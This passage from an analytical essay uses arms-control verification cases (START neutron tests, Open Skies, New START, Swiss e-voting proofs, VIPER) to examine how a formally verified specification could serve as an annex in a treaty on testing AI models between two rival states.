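Writing this rule as a program would raise questions, such as what to do when the average is exactly 450 counts. The host must move only if the average is greater than 450, but must keep measuring until it is less than 450. One programmer might accept 450, while another might send the host to a new location.

The agreement also calls for the square root "to two decimal places" but does not specify whether to round or cut off the remaining digits. The choice usually makes no difference, but if the two background counts are 159 and 160, then B = 159.5 and √B = 12.629… Cutting off the digits gives 12.62 and a comparison number of 210, while rounding gives 12.63 and a comparison number of 211. An object with an average of 211 would pass under one reading and fail under the other.

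Even the worked example above depends on an interpretation. The agreement requires the host to round an object's average up "if not a whole number", but the sentence about the comparison number omits this condition. The result "shall be rounded up to the higher whole number", so a very literal reader could turn 140 into 141.

These problems don't matter physically, because one neutron more or less is no evidence of a weapon, but they could matter to a host facing a public accusation over a single count. The gap at 450 reappears in the *Annex on Inspection Activities* to New START, the treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, although that annex lets the parties agree on a different limit. If each side had written a small program from the 1995 text and run it on every possible average up to 451 counts, they would have found the first two problems immediately, and probably the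 third.

### How often a harmless object fails

Suppose the object is harmless and the true average count is μ both at the object and where the host measures the background. Neutron counts of this kind follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so each count has variance μ. The average of two counts has variance μ/2. The difference between the object's average and the background average therefore has variance

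μ/2 + μ/2 = μ,

and its standard deviation is √μ. The object fails if its average exceeds the background average by more than about 4√μ, or four standard deviations. For a normal distribution this happens with a probability of about 0.00003, once in roughly 30,000 measurements.

B is itself a measurement, so it varies too. If B were known exactly, only the object's average would vary, with a standard deviation of √(μ/2). In that case, 4√μ would be about 5.7 standard deviations, and the false-alarm rate would be about one in 130 million. The figure of one in 30,000 is a little too low, because an unusually low background reading also lowers the threshold. For μ = 100, a calculation that includes this effect gives roughly one in 10,000. With four measurement points on a cruise missile, the rate could be up to four times as high, which is still good protection for an honest host.

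### How the host's choice of location weakens the test

The inspecting party cares about the opposite error, a nuclear object that passes. Here the choice of location matters, and Agreement 34 leaves it to the host. Let b be the background where the host measures it, b′ the background next to the object, and s the extra counts that the object itself adds. Ignoring random variation, the object passes if

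b′ + s ≤ b + 4√b.

| Background where the host measures it | Background next to the object | Comparison number | Extra counts that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| 400 | 400 | 480 | 80 |
| 400 | 100 | 480 | 380 |
| 449 | 25 | 534 | 509 |

In the first three rows, the background is the same in both places. A noisier site makes the test only moderately less sensitive: raising the background from 100 to 400 counts doubles what an object can add. The last two rows are much worse for the inspectors because the host measures the background somewhere noisy and the object somewhere quiet, so the difference between the two places also works in the object's favor.

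A host could arrange this without touching the detector. Many background neutrons come from cosmic rays, and thick concrete stops some of them, so the host could measure the background outdoors and the object in a bunker. It could also measure the background near real warheads. Agreement 34 requires a distance of ten meters from the inspected object but sets no minimum distance from other weapons. New START prevents the second method by requiring the background measurement to take place at least 50 meters from the missile's front section or from the bomber. At 50 meters, the neutron flux from a small source is about 1/25 of its level at 10 meters. The annex does not explain the change, and it still allows the host to choose where both measurements take place.

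The weakness may have had little effect on detecting plutonium weapons. Four kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium emit roughly 240,000 neutrons per second, about 80 times as many as the calibration source, and the inspectors could have the detector placed within centimeters of the object. Without heavy shielding, the count would probably be far above every number in the table. The weakness matters more for a shielded weapon or one that contains little plutonium. A weapon made only with highly enriched uranium might pass even if the background were measured honestly, because it emits very few neutrons and the procedure defines "non-nuclear" as emitting few neutrons.

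Would a written property list have exposed the problem? A list for this test would need at least two statements:

- a harmless object fails with a probability of at most α;
- for every choice of locations that the rules allow, an object that adds at least s counts passes with a probability of at most β.

The four standard deviations in the decision rule show that the negotiators had something like the α statement in mind. To write the β statement, they would have had to choose a value of s, and so decide which weapons the test had to detect. An attempt to prove the β statement for s = 380 and a small β would fail, and the fourth row of the table gives the attack trace.

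However, the list would have worked only with a suitable protocol model. A modeler who used one symbol for the background everywhere would have assumed that b and b′ were equal, and could then have proved the β statement for a much smaller s than the rules allow. The three-party model of 5G hid an attack in the same way, by treating two things as one. The negotiators may also have noticed the weakness and accepted it. When inspectors tested the detector at the site, they took a background reading at an agreed location and could compare it with the host's, but the decision rule does not use that reading. A simple repair would require the two readings to agree within 30 percent.

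Other parts of Agreement 34 also guard against cheating. To find out whether a missile container blocks neutrons, the host places the calibration source inside it, takes two counts outside, and then repeats the measurement at the same distance without the container. If fewer than half of the neutrons get through, the report records it. When the host removes an object from a missile out of the inspectors' sight, the inspectors may watch or seal every exit so that nobody can bring in a substitute. State B would want similar protection against anyone substituting a tamer model.

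### Certification without a signature

The 1992 Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph it. As Brookings' *The case for Open Skies* explains, a country that wanted to use a digital sensor had to send technical data to all the other members and then demonstrate the equipment. The treaty limited how much detail the images could show, so the examiners could test the sensor against a set limit. By June 2014 all 34 members had certified a Russian digital sensor for the An-30B aircraft, according to TASS's *US certifies Russia’s new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights*.

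More than 70 experts from 23 countries examined the next Russian aircraft, the Tu-214ON, over ten days, as Russian Aviation's *US certifies Russian Tu-214 aircraft for Open Skies Treaty flights* (2018) reports. On 11 September 2018 the United States declined to sign the resulting document and gave no explanation, according to Reif's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (2018). Approval had to be unanimous. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says* (2018) cites a Russian military newspaper's report that 22 members had certified the aircraft, and a Russian official's statement that the head of the US delegation had referred to direct instructions from Washington. It also quotes the security analyst Steffan Watkins, who saw no technical reason for the refusal because the aircraft carried the same digital camera as its predecessor.

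A week later the United States reversed its decision. A State Department official said the inspection had verified that the aircraft and its sensor met all the treaty's requirements, according to Defense News' *US reverses course, certifies Russian Open Skies aircraft* (2018). The United States signed on 24 September, 13 days after refusing. The delay stopped no flights, because a separate dispute in the treaty's consultative commission had already kept the 2018 flights from starting.

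No public account of the episode mentions a failed measurement, so a machine-checked proof would probably not have produced the missing signature any sooner. It might have made the refusal more embarrassing, but 22 signatures from other countries had already done that. Treating silence as agreement would help more. Under New START, a type of inspection aircraft counted as agreed unless the other side objected within ten days. State A and State B could apply the same rule to a property that both have proved, and require any objection to identify the step in the proof that fails.

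Technical approval did not keep the treaty going either. The US Air Force spent $41.5 million in fiscal year 2020 on digital sensors for its two Open Skies aircraft. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, and *U.S. Open Skies Aircraft Destined for Scrapyard* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) reports that the Air Force then planned to scrap the aircraft and dispose of the sensors.

### A manual for inspections that cannot begin

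The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, provides for inspections at places where a secret nuclear test may have occurred. Inspectors need an operational manual that sets out what they may measure and where. Delegates began drafting it in the late 1990s and were still revising it more than two decades later, although experts had tried out procedures in large exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

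The treaty has never entered into force, which prevents any on-site inspection (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*). The delegates therefore have no deadline, and no real inspection has tested their text. Agreement 34 was finished less than a year after START entered into force, when inspections were already under way. It also needed the consent of only five governments, while more than 180 have signed the test ban. Either difference could explain much of the delay, and two cases are too few to separate their effects. For the AI test, both suggest that two states that have already scheduled a first trial are more likely to finish a specification than a large group with no date in mind.

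### The end of New START

Agreement 34 lapsed with START in December 2009, but New START kept its decision rule. The negotiating teams included former START inspectors, whose experience helped simplify the procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. In New START's first 11 months, the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia, and Russia carried out 17 in the United States.

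The new annex keeps the multiplier of four and the 450-count limit, but it makes several changes besides the 50-meter distance. The electronic counter may now calculate the result automatically, and the host can demand a hand check of the arithmetic, which is a small version of running a second checker. The host may supply the detector if the treaty's commission agrees. If the host leaves the object on the missile or bomber during the measurement, the inspectors use a different multiplier because other weapons are nearby. The parties agreed on those multipliers in the commission, and the annex does not list them, so nobody could write the complete algorithm from the annex alone.

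In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START. It promised to respect the limits on weapons but stopped carrying out the verification provisions and attending the treaty's commission, according to NTI. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the central limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). The offer did not include verification, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*. Six days after the treaty expired, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear risks in Shenzhen on 19 November without a major breakthrough, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

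Neither country now has a treaty obligation to admit the other's inspectors to its missile bases. The procedures are still published, and a new treaty could copy them, as New START copied START, but the experience behind them is harder to preserve. Mayhew and colleagues warn that future negotiators may be less capable if talks stay stalled, and those negotiators would not learn from the texts alone why the multiplier is four or why the background measurement moved from 10 meters to 50. If the drafters of a formal specification record the reason for each rule and each omission, their successors can change a number without guessing what it was meant to protect.

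### How close these texts come to a specification

Agreement 34 contains most of a protocol model. It assigns each action to the host or the inspectors and specifies the order of the actions, the exact conditions for continuing and the contents of the report. The hotline texts are less complete, since they specify who makes the keys but leave the key format and the operators' instructions to other documents. These agreements are good evidence that hostile governments can negotiate very detailed technical rules, down to a square root, when both want the procedure to work.

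Both omit the threat model and the property list. A reader can partly reconstruct them by asking what each rule is for. Sealing the exits makes sense only if someone might swap the object, and the container test only if someone might shield it. But this method finds only the dangers for which the drafters wrote a rule, so it would miss the host's choice of background location, which no rule covers. There is also no evidence that rivals would agree to write down their fears about each other, and not having to do so may have made it easier to agree on a procedure.

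Agreement 34 would be a good subject for a first joint exercise. The text is public, the treaty has lapsed and the decision rule fits on one page. A team from each of two rival countries could write the agreement as a formal specification, with its own list of attackers and properties, and the two teams could then compare results. The work would take weeks and put no secrets at risk. It would also test whether the teams can agree on what the procedure is supposed to prevent, a step for which the treaty record offers no precedent.

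## Could a verified specification serve as a treaty annex?

Agreement 34 and the hotline texts were ordinary prose, which lawyers know how to adopt, translate and amend. A formal specification raises harder legal questions: who must consent to it, how quickly the states can repair it after someone finds an attack, and which text prevails when the formula and the English or Chinese version disagree.

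### Three legal forms

The states could make the specification an integral annex, a part of the treaty with the same legal force as its articles. New START had 16 articles, a Protocol in ten parts and three technical annexes. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the US Senate, the Protocol and Annexes were integral parts of the treaty and entered into force with it. Legislators who approve such a treaty also approve every line of its annexes, and an amendment normally has to go through the same process. New START took ten months from signature to entry into force, which is far too long to wait to amend the specification if someone has found a way to read State B's questions.

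Some arms control treaties have allowed technical changes without ratification. Graham and Ifft (1991), in *Legal Aspects of Bilateral Arms Control Treaties*, trace this practice to the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. The two governments expected to change its technical protocols often, so they agreed that technical changes to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness" would not count as amendments and would not need ratification. Article XV of New START similarly let its consultative commission change the Protocol and Annexes if the changes did not affect substantive rights or obligations.

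A second form is incorporation by reference. The treaty would identify the specification file by its hash in a single sentence, and legislators would receive the file separately. Neither side could then change the file without the other being able to notice. But correcting a misspelled comment also changes the hash, so if the hash is in a treaty article, even that correction would require an amendment. The states could avoid this by letting the commission record a new hash.

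The hash has to protect against cheating by a state that helps write the specification, as well as against later forgery. With a good 256-bit hash, finding a second file with the same hash as a given one takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, but finding any two files that share a hash takes only about 2¹²⁸. A state that helps write the specification could try the easier attack, propose one file and later produce the other. Neither attack is feasible today, but in 2017 researchers made such a pair for SHA-1, an older 160-bit hash. The file should also include the definition of the language it uses, because the same symbols can mean different things in different tools. Tamarin and ProVerif, for example, can give different verdicts on what looks like the same statement.

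Third, the commission could adopt the specification itself, as START's commission adopted Agreement 34. Government delegates would then give consent, using a power their legislatures had approved in advance. New START's commission had to meet whenever either side asked, and at least twice a year unless the parties agreed otherwise. Its work was confidential, so the states would need a different rule if they wanted outside researchers to look for attacks.

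| | Integral annex | File fixed by its hash | Commission document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who consents | Governments, with their legislatures where domestic law requires it | The same bodies, when they approve the article containing the hash | Government delegates |
| How the states amend it | By treaty amendment, or through the commission for technical changes | By treaty amendment, unless the commission may record a new hash | By a new commission decision |
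| Likely speed | Months or years for an amendment | The same | Weeks or months, if both sides want the change |
| Main weakness | Slow repair | Any correction changes the hash | Limited powers and possible secrecy |

### When a change is only technical

The fast route is open only to changes that do not affect "substantive rights or obligations". Under New START, both governments had to agree that a change met this condition, so either could block the fast route by calling the change substantive. A formal specification would let them use a computer to settle part of the question of whether a change is substantive.

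Suppose the old file guarantees a property φ against an attacker T. A new file preserves this guarantee if it contains a proof of some property φ′ against an attacker T′, where

φ′ implies φ, and T ⊆ T′.

The new promise is at least as strong as the old one, and it holds against an attacker with at least the same capabilities. When the promise compares two runs, the attacker has to stay the same.

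The test has a loophole because properties refer to events that the protocol model records, such as Load(B, q). If a drafter records this event only after the enclave confirms receiving the questions, the secrecy property looks unchanged but no longer covers questions that B has sent and A has intercepted. The states therefore have to compare the events as well as the formulas.

Some changes affect rights without weakening any property:

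| Change | Effect on the proved guarantees | Suitable consent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a comment | None | Commission |
| Switch to a replacement encryption scheme with completed proofs | None | Commission |
| Add an attacker capability | Stronger | Commission, unless a state has to accept new duties or a new test site |
| Remove an attacker capability | Weaker | Treaty amendment |
| Raise the limit from 10 runs to 20 | None, but B learns more about A's model | Treaty amendment |

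Different parts of the specification need different legal forms. The states should put the purpose of the test, the limits on its use and a plain statement of each property into the ratified treaty. The commission could then adopt the file containing the protocol model and the proofs, record its hash, and replace it when the computer check shows, and both governments agree, that nobody has lost a protection. The states could then quickly fix a flaw that allows an attack, without letting a few delegates rewrite what the legislatures approved.

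### What draft AI treaties provide

Two drafts from 2025 divide the work in a similar way. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban the development of superintelligence. It leaves most details to annexes that it does not write out in full. A conference of all parties would adopt and revise the annexes on the recommendation of a 15-member council. A treaty amendment recommended by the council would pass unless a party rejected it within 90 days.

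*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) revises this plan and gives more power to the United States and China. These two countries would initially form the whole council, and each could veto any decision by the technical body. If both agreed, they could also amend the treaty for every party. Bracketed notes in the draft mark where an annex would have to define AI chips, list manufacturing equipment or describe how inspectors monitor training.

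Both drafts allow changes fast enough for software. The head of the technical body could change certain limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. But neither draft stops the head from issuing the same change again on day 31. Scher and colleagues' version also contains a broken reference. Its Article VIII lets the technical body redefine restricted research by the process in Article III, but the list of articles that process covers omits Article VIII, except for emergency changes. The earlier draft's list includes it. A lawyer would probably treat the omission as a slip, but a program following the text would have no rule to apply. Writing even these administrative powers as formal rules would probably have exposed both gaps.

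*Treaty-Following AI* takes nearly the opposite approach, proposing that states deploy AI agents that read a treaty's ordinary text and refuse instructions that would violate it. This avoids translating the treaty into a formal language, but the agents would have to interpret vague words, a task that a formal specification tries to remove from the test.

### English, Chinese and the formal text

Treaties between rivals usually have at least two authentic texts, which are versions that the parties have agreed are legally definitive. *Article 33. Interpretation of treaties authenticated in two or more languages*, a chapter in a legal commentary, notes that the parties may notice differences between the texts only some time after they conclude the treaty. For example, the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere forbids an explosion that spreads radioactive "debris" beyond the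 testing state's borders. Graham and Ifft explain that the English word includes gas, while the equally authoritative Russian word covers only particles. The two governments accused each other of violations for years.

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 contains the standard rules for such cases. China is a party to it. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law. Under Article 31, a treaty's words have their ordinary meaning, read in context, which includes the annexes, and in light of the treaty's purpose. A word can also have a special meaning if the parties intended one, so a treaty could define "secret" as a particular formula in the property list. Later agreements between the parties, which could include commission decisions, also guide interpretation.

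Article 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows readers to consult the negotiating record to confirm a meaning or resolve an ambiguity. The drafters' written reasons for each simplification could therefore become evidence in a dispute. This is useful, but it gives negotiators a motive to be less candid in those reasons.

Article 33 covers conflicts between versions of a treaty in different languages. All authentic texts have equal authority unless the parties agree that one prevails, and their terms are presumed to mean the same thing. If a real difference remains, readers must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts. It is unclear whether Tamarin's notation is a "language" in this sense, so the treaty should declare whether the formal text is authentic.

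Reconciling the different texts can work well. Suppose the English text lets State B repeat "a failed run", which could mean that the AI model failed the test or that the machine stopped. The Chinese text refers to a run that did not finish, and the formal rule permits a repeat only if no result has been released. All three texts then fit the narrower reading, that State B may repeat a run only if the machine stopped.

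A verified specification works badly as a treaty annex when it contains an error. Suppose both prose texts allow ten runs, but the counter in the protocol model starts at 0 and permits another run while its value is at most 10. The machine will then allow eleven runs, and no interpretation can reconcile the formal text with the prose. If the formal text prevails, State A has conceded a run that nobody negotiated. If the prose prevails, the eleventh run is illegal, but the machine still permits it because it matches its proved specification.

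The states should therefore divide authority between the formal text and the prose. Article 33 permits them to choose which text prevails. The formal text could prevail on what the participants send and check, because only that text has a proof, while the prose could govern rights and limits, such as the number of runs. If the two conflict, testing should stop until the states correct one of them.

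### Errors in a proved text

The Vienna Convention distinguishes errors of wording, which Article 79 covers, from errors of fact. If the parties agree that the text contains a mistake or that two language versions do not match, they can initial a correction, exchange documents or sign a new version. By default, the corrected text replaces the faulty one from the beginning.

This would suit a specification in which someone had swapped the random number and the channel key, so that no honest run could finish. It is less suitable for the counter, because if B had already used the eleventh run when the states corrected the limit to ten, the correction would make a previously permitted run unauthorized. The annex should therefore apply corrections only to later runs. Article 79 also provides no way to correct a text if one party denies that it contains an error.

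Article 48 covers a more serious problem. It lets a state claim that its consent is invalid if an essential basis for that consent was a fact that was false when the parties concluded the treaty, unless the state contributed to the error or had reason to suspect it. Suppose the states assume that an encryption scheme is secure, and a mathematician breaks it two years later. The computers and methods may be new, but the weakness was there when the states signed. Lawyers could disagree about whether the states had relied on a false fact or had only made a bad prediction.

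The threat model can largely settle this argument in advance. If it lists the failure of any encryption scheme as a possible event, both states knew of the risk and will find it hard to plead error. They should then provide for suspension and repair, since invalidating the treaty would be an extreme response to a broken cipher. If State A already knew of the attack and misled State B about it, Article 49, on fraud, might give B a stronger claim, although B would have to show what A knew.

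A judge is unlikely to decide any of these questions. Graham and Ifft describe bilateral arms-control treaties as "self-enforcing", because the two powers would not accept a court or a mediator in matters of national security. The legal rules would mainly shape the arguments delegates make to each other in the commission.

### Swiss voting law

Swiss law already requires proofs for online voting protocols. The *Federal Chancellery Ordinance on Electronic Voting* (2022) requires one symbolic proof, the kind that Tamarin and ProVerif produce, and one cryptographic proof, which shows that breaking the protocol would require breaking its underlying cryptography. The ordinance also specifies its authoritative text, and the English translation carries a notice that it has no legal force.

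The ordinance also defines the attacker that the protocol must withstand. It lists the participants, such as the voter, the voter's device, the printing office and the auditors, and specifies which of them can be assumed trustworthy when proving each property. Servers called control components, arranged in groups, process the votes. The protocol must prevent undetected manipulation even if only one server in each group is honest. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights*, a report explaining the 2022 rules, describes the protocol as abstract instructions on what each participant must calculate, store and send.

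These rules followed the discovery of a flaw in an online voting system. By 2019, 15 cantons had held more than 300 online voting trials. Early that year, Swiss Post, the national postal service, published the source code of a new system. In March, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found that the system's operator could change votes and still produce a mathematical proof that the count was correct.

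The flaw was in the step that shuffles encrypted votes to hide who cast them. The server has to prove that it only reordered the votes, and for this it commits to secret numbers. In simplified form, a commitment to m is

c = gᵐ hʳ,

where g and h are public and r is random. The server cannot later claim that it committed to a different number, provided that nobody knows an x for which h = gˣ. The system did not make the server show that it had chosen h fairly. A server that knew x could pick any other number m′, set

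r′ = r + (m − m′)/x,

and present c as a commitment to m′, because gᵐ′ hʳ′ has the same value. The auditors' software would then accept a false proof. The researchers also found a flaw that could make valid votes look like nonsense, which nobody would count.

The earlier certifications, which cantons or system operators had commissioned, missed the flaws, and the Chancellery concluded that they had not been effective. Both Swiss systems had left service by mid-2019. Under the 2022 rules, the Chancellery itself commissions most of the examinations from independent experts. Operators must publish their code and documentation and pay people who report flaws. The Chancellery now licenses only systems that let voters and auditors detect manipulation. At most 30 percent of a canton's electorate and 10 percent of the national electorate may use them, with exceptions for voters abroad and some voters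 with disabilities.

Researchers have continued to examine the system. In March 2021, they reported that parts of the revised version checked whether a message had a valid signature but not whether it came from the right machine. The written protocol had not described authentication in enough detail. *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* (Adamiste, 2025), another report for the Chancellery, was issued in December 2025, more than six years after the original failure.

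The Swiss case shows that a government can write assumptions about attackers and requirements for proofs into binding law. Its division of consent could also serve as a model. Parliament passed the act that allows trials, the Federal Council sets the limits on their size, and the Chancellery writes the technical requirements. But Switzerland can refuse a license to an operator that objects. State A and State B have no authority above them, so they would have to agree on the examiners and on what happens after a bad report.

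### What "proved" meant for VIPER

The British Ministry of Defence's research laboratory at Malvern designed the VIPER microprocessor in the 1980s for equipment whose failure could kill people. Its promoters described the design as mathematically proved. Charter Technologies, a small company that had bought rights to market the chip, sued the ministry in 1991, alleging that this description was false.

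The designers had described the chip at four levels, from a general specification down to a circuit of logic gates. Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used a proof assistant to prove that the top two levels corresponded. She completed only part of the proof for the next level. At the lowest level, the laboratory combined mathematical argument with systematic testing. Computational Logic, an American company, reviewed the work for NASA and called the result a partial verification.

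Both sides could describe the same work accurately and still disagree about whether to call it a proof. The ministry's defenders thought the whole chain of arguments and tests should count as one, while critics wanted a complete formal proof from the specification to the gates. Cohn had warned in 1989 that neither a physical chip nor its designer's intentions are mathematical objects, so a proof can only relate one description to another. Charter went out of business before the trial, and no judge ruled on the question. A few years earlier, Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied the dispute, had predicted with two colleagues that a court would one day have to decide what a mathematical proof is.

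A treaty can avoid this dispute by defining the word. A property φ could count as proved if there is a proof file π such that, for every checker c on the agreed list,

c(F, φ, π) = accept,

and π uses only assumptions that appear in the specification F. This definition does not include the machine. The annex would need a separate term, such as "inspected", for what the states know about the equipment.

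### A one-page annex for the AI test

An annex for State A and State B might read as follows. The numbers are only illustrations.

1. Text. The specification is the file F, identified by two hashes made with different functions. F contains the protocol model, the threat model, the property list, the definition of its language, and an explanation of every rule and omission in English and Chinese.
2. Model. The participants are State A, State B and the enclave, at a site that both states guard. They send and check only what F prescribes.
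3. Attackers. The attacker controls the network, may act as either state, and can break any one encryption scheme. F lists the attacks it excludes, including hidden devices at the site.
4. Properties. State B does not learn the weights, and State A does not learn the questions. Every result comes from a new run of the agreed code on the committed weights and the loaded questions. An honest run can end in a pass or a fail. Neither state can distinguish secrets of the other that give the same result.
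5. Checkers. A property is proved when two checkers chosen by each state accept a finished proof. F marks every other property as unproved, names the verifiers that found no attack, and sets a date for a new attempt.
6. Runs. State B may obtain ten pass/fail results per model and three per question set. A run counts when the enclave releases a result. After two runs without a result, the commission meets within seven days.
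7. Notice. A state that learns of a flaw in F, a proof, a checker or the equipment names the affected property within 72 hours. It need not reveal the method of attack.
8. Suspension. Either state may suspend testing at once. The suspension ends after 30 days unless that state supplies an attack trace, identifies a faulty proof step or inspection result, or adds an attacker capability to F.
9. Repair. Either state may propose a new file. Both states check every property again. The commission adopts the file within 60 days if it weakens no property, removes no attacker capability and changes no right or duty. Other changes require an amendment.
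10. Conflict. F prevails on messages and checks, and the English and Chinese texts prevail on rights and limits. Testing stops until the states resolve any conflict.

The notice clause is the hardest to enforce. A state that plans to exploit an attack will not report it, and the other state may never be able to show when the first knew of it. The clause mainly helps a state that wants to report a flaw without exposing its intelligence sources. The suspension clause lets a state stop the tests for a long time by adding capabilities. Replacement schemes with completed proofs would limit this, but only for capabilities the states had foreseen.

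### What the states can trade

Negotiators can compromise on numerical terms. If A wants to allow five runs and B wants 20, they can agree on 12. They can bargain the same way over notice periods, expiry dates and the length of a suspension.

They can also trade the number of tests against the detail of each answer without increasing A's maximum loss. If A accepts a limit of 10 bits per model, B could take ten pass/fail answers at 1 bit each, or five answers on a four-step scale at 2 bits each.

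Other terms have no midpoint, such as whether the signed report contains the enclave's channel key. Leaving the key out lets A read the questions. A concession on one part of the specification can also undo another part. If B lets A host the machine in return for more runs, A can open it, and the old secrecy proof no longer applies. Negotiators should therefore consider the protocol model, the threat model and the properties together, and rerun the proofs before they accept any trade among them.

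The rules on suspension and repair also depend on each other. A state that can suspend the tests without having to consider repairs can end them whenever it likes. If the states must repair flaws but cannot suspend the tests, they have to keep testing while a known attack still works.

### Objections to a formal annex

Diplomats sometimes need ambiguity. In the SALT II talks of the 1970s, the United States wanted to stop the Soviet Union from encrypting the radio data that its missiles sent during test flights. The Soviet Union refused, so the two sides agreed to ban encryption that impeded verification, without settling which encryption did so. The Soviet Union then encrypted more, and the United States accused it of a violation. Graham and Ifft still see a case for the vague clause, because the alternative was no clause. Another vague provision never caused a problem. After the two sides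 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, they agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations.

A formal annex leaves room for such compromises in the rest of the treaty. The states could disagree about what makes an AI model "dangerous" and still test it with B's questions. They cannot leave the protocol vague, since the enclave either sends a message or does not, and whoever writes the software will settle any point that the diplomats left open. States can also exploit missing criteria. The 1972 treaty on missile defenses exempted radars that track objects in space but did not explain how to recognize one. The Soviet Union claimed this exemption for a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, and admitted only in 1989 that the radar violated the treaty.

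Another objection is that the officials who approve the annex cannot read it. This is already true of many treaties. Graham and Ifft expected START to exceed 800 pages and called it "probably beyond the comprehension of the average adult". Still, any lawyer with enough time can read a treaty of that length. The published 5G model has only about 500 lines, but they are written in Tamarin, which few people in either government could read. Those few would gain a great deal of influence.

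A plain explanation helps, but the technical words in it can still mislead. The Swiss rules use "trustworthy" for the parts of the voting system that most need protection, because the proof assumes that no attacker controls them. The Chancellery's report explains this in a paragraph, since an official could easily conclude that those parts are already safe. Each government should ask its experts to show legislators what the annex permits, for example by running it and explaining an attack that becomes possible when they delete one rule.

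The objection that a proof creates false confidence has more evidence behind it. The Swiss auditors' software would have accepted a false proof of the count, and VIPER's buyers understood "proved" more broadly than the work justified. Listing the assumptions beside each property and marking some properties as unproved would reduce this danger but not remove it, because a minister defending the agreement in public will probably say that mathematicians have proved the test secure. The states should therefore arrange for independent examiners to publish their doubts, as Switzerland now does.

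Finally, political will may matter more than any text. After the INF Treaty took effect in 1988, negotiators spent almost two years writing a 150-page memorandum on inspection procedures. The United States carried out about 200 inspections in the first year without it. Graham and Ifft conclude that goodwill can make up for missing procedures, and that detailed procedures protect a treaty if goodwill later fades. New START gives reason to doubt the second conclusion. Its procedures were complete, but Russia refused in August 2022 to resume inspections that the two sides had paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

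An annex would not have changed that decision, and it could not force State A to open its data center. It addresses the risk that State B will reveal its questions to A during the test. The INF inspectors mostly counted and measured missiles, and could begin without handing over secrets of their own. In the AI test, B has to put its questions into a machine that A may be able to read. Even a government that badly wants the test to succeed has good reason to refuse until it knows which attacks the machine can withstand.
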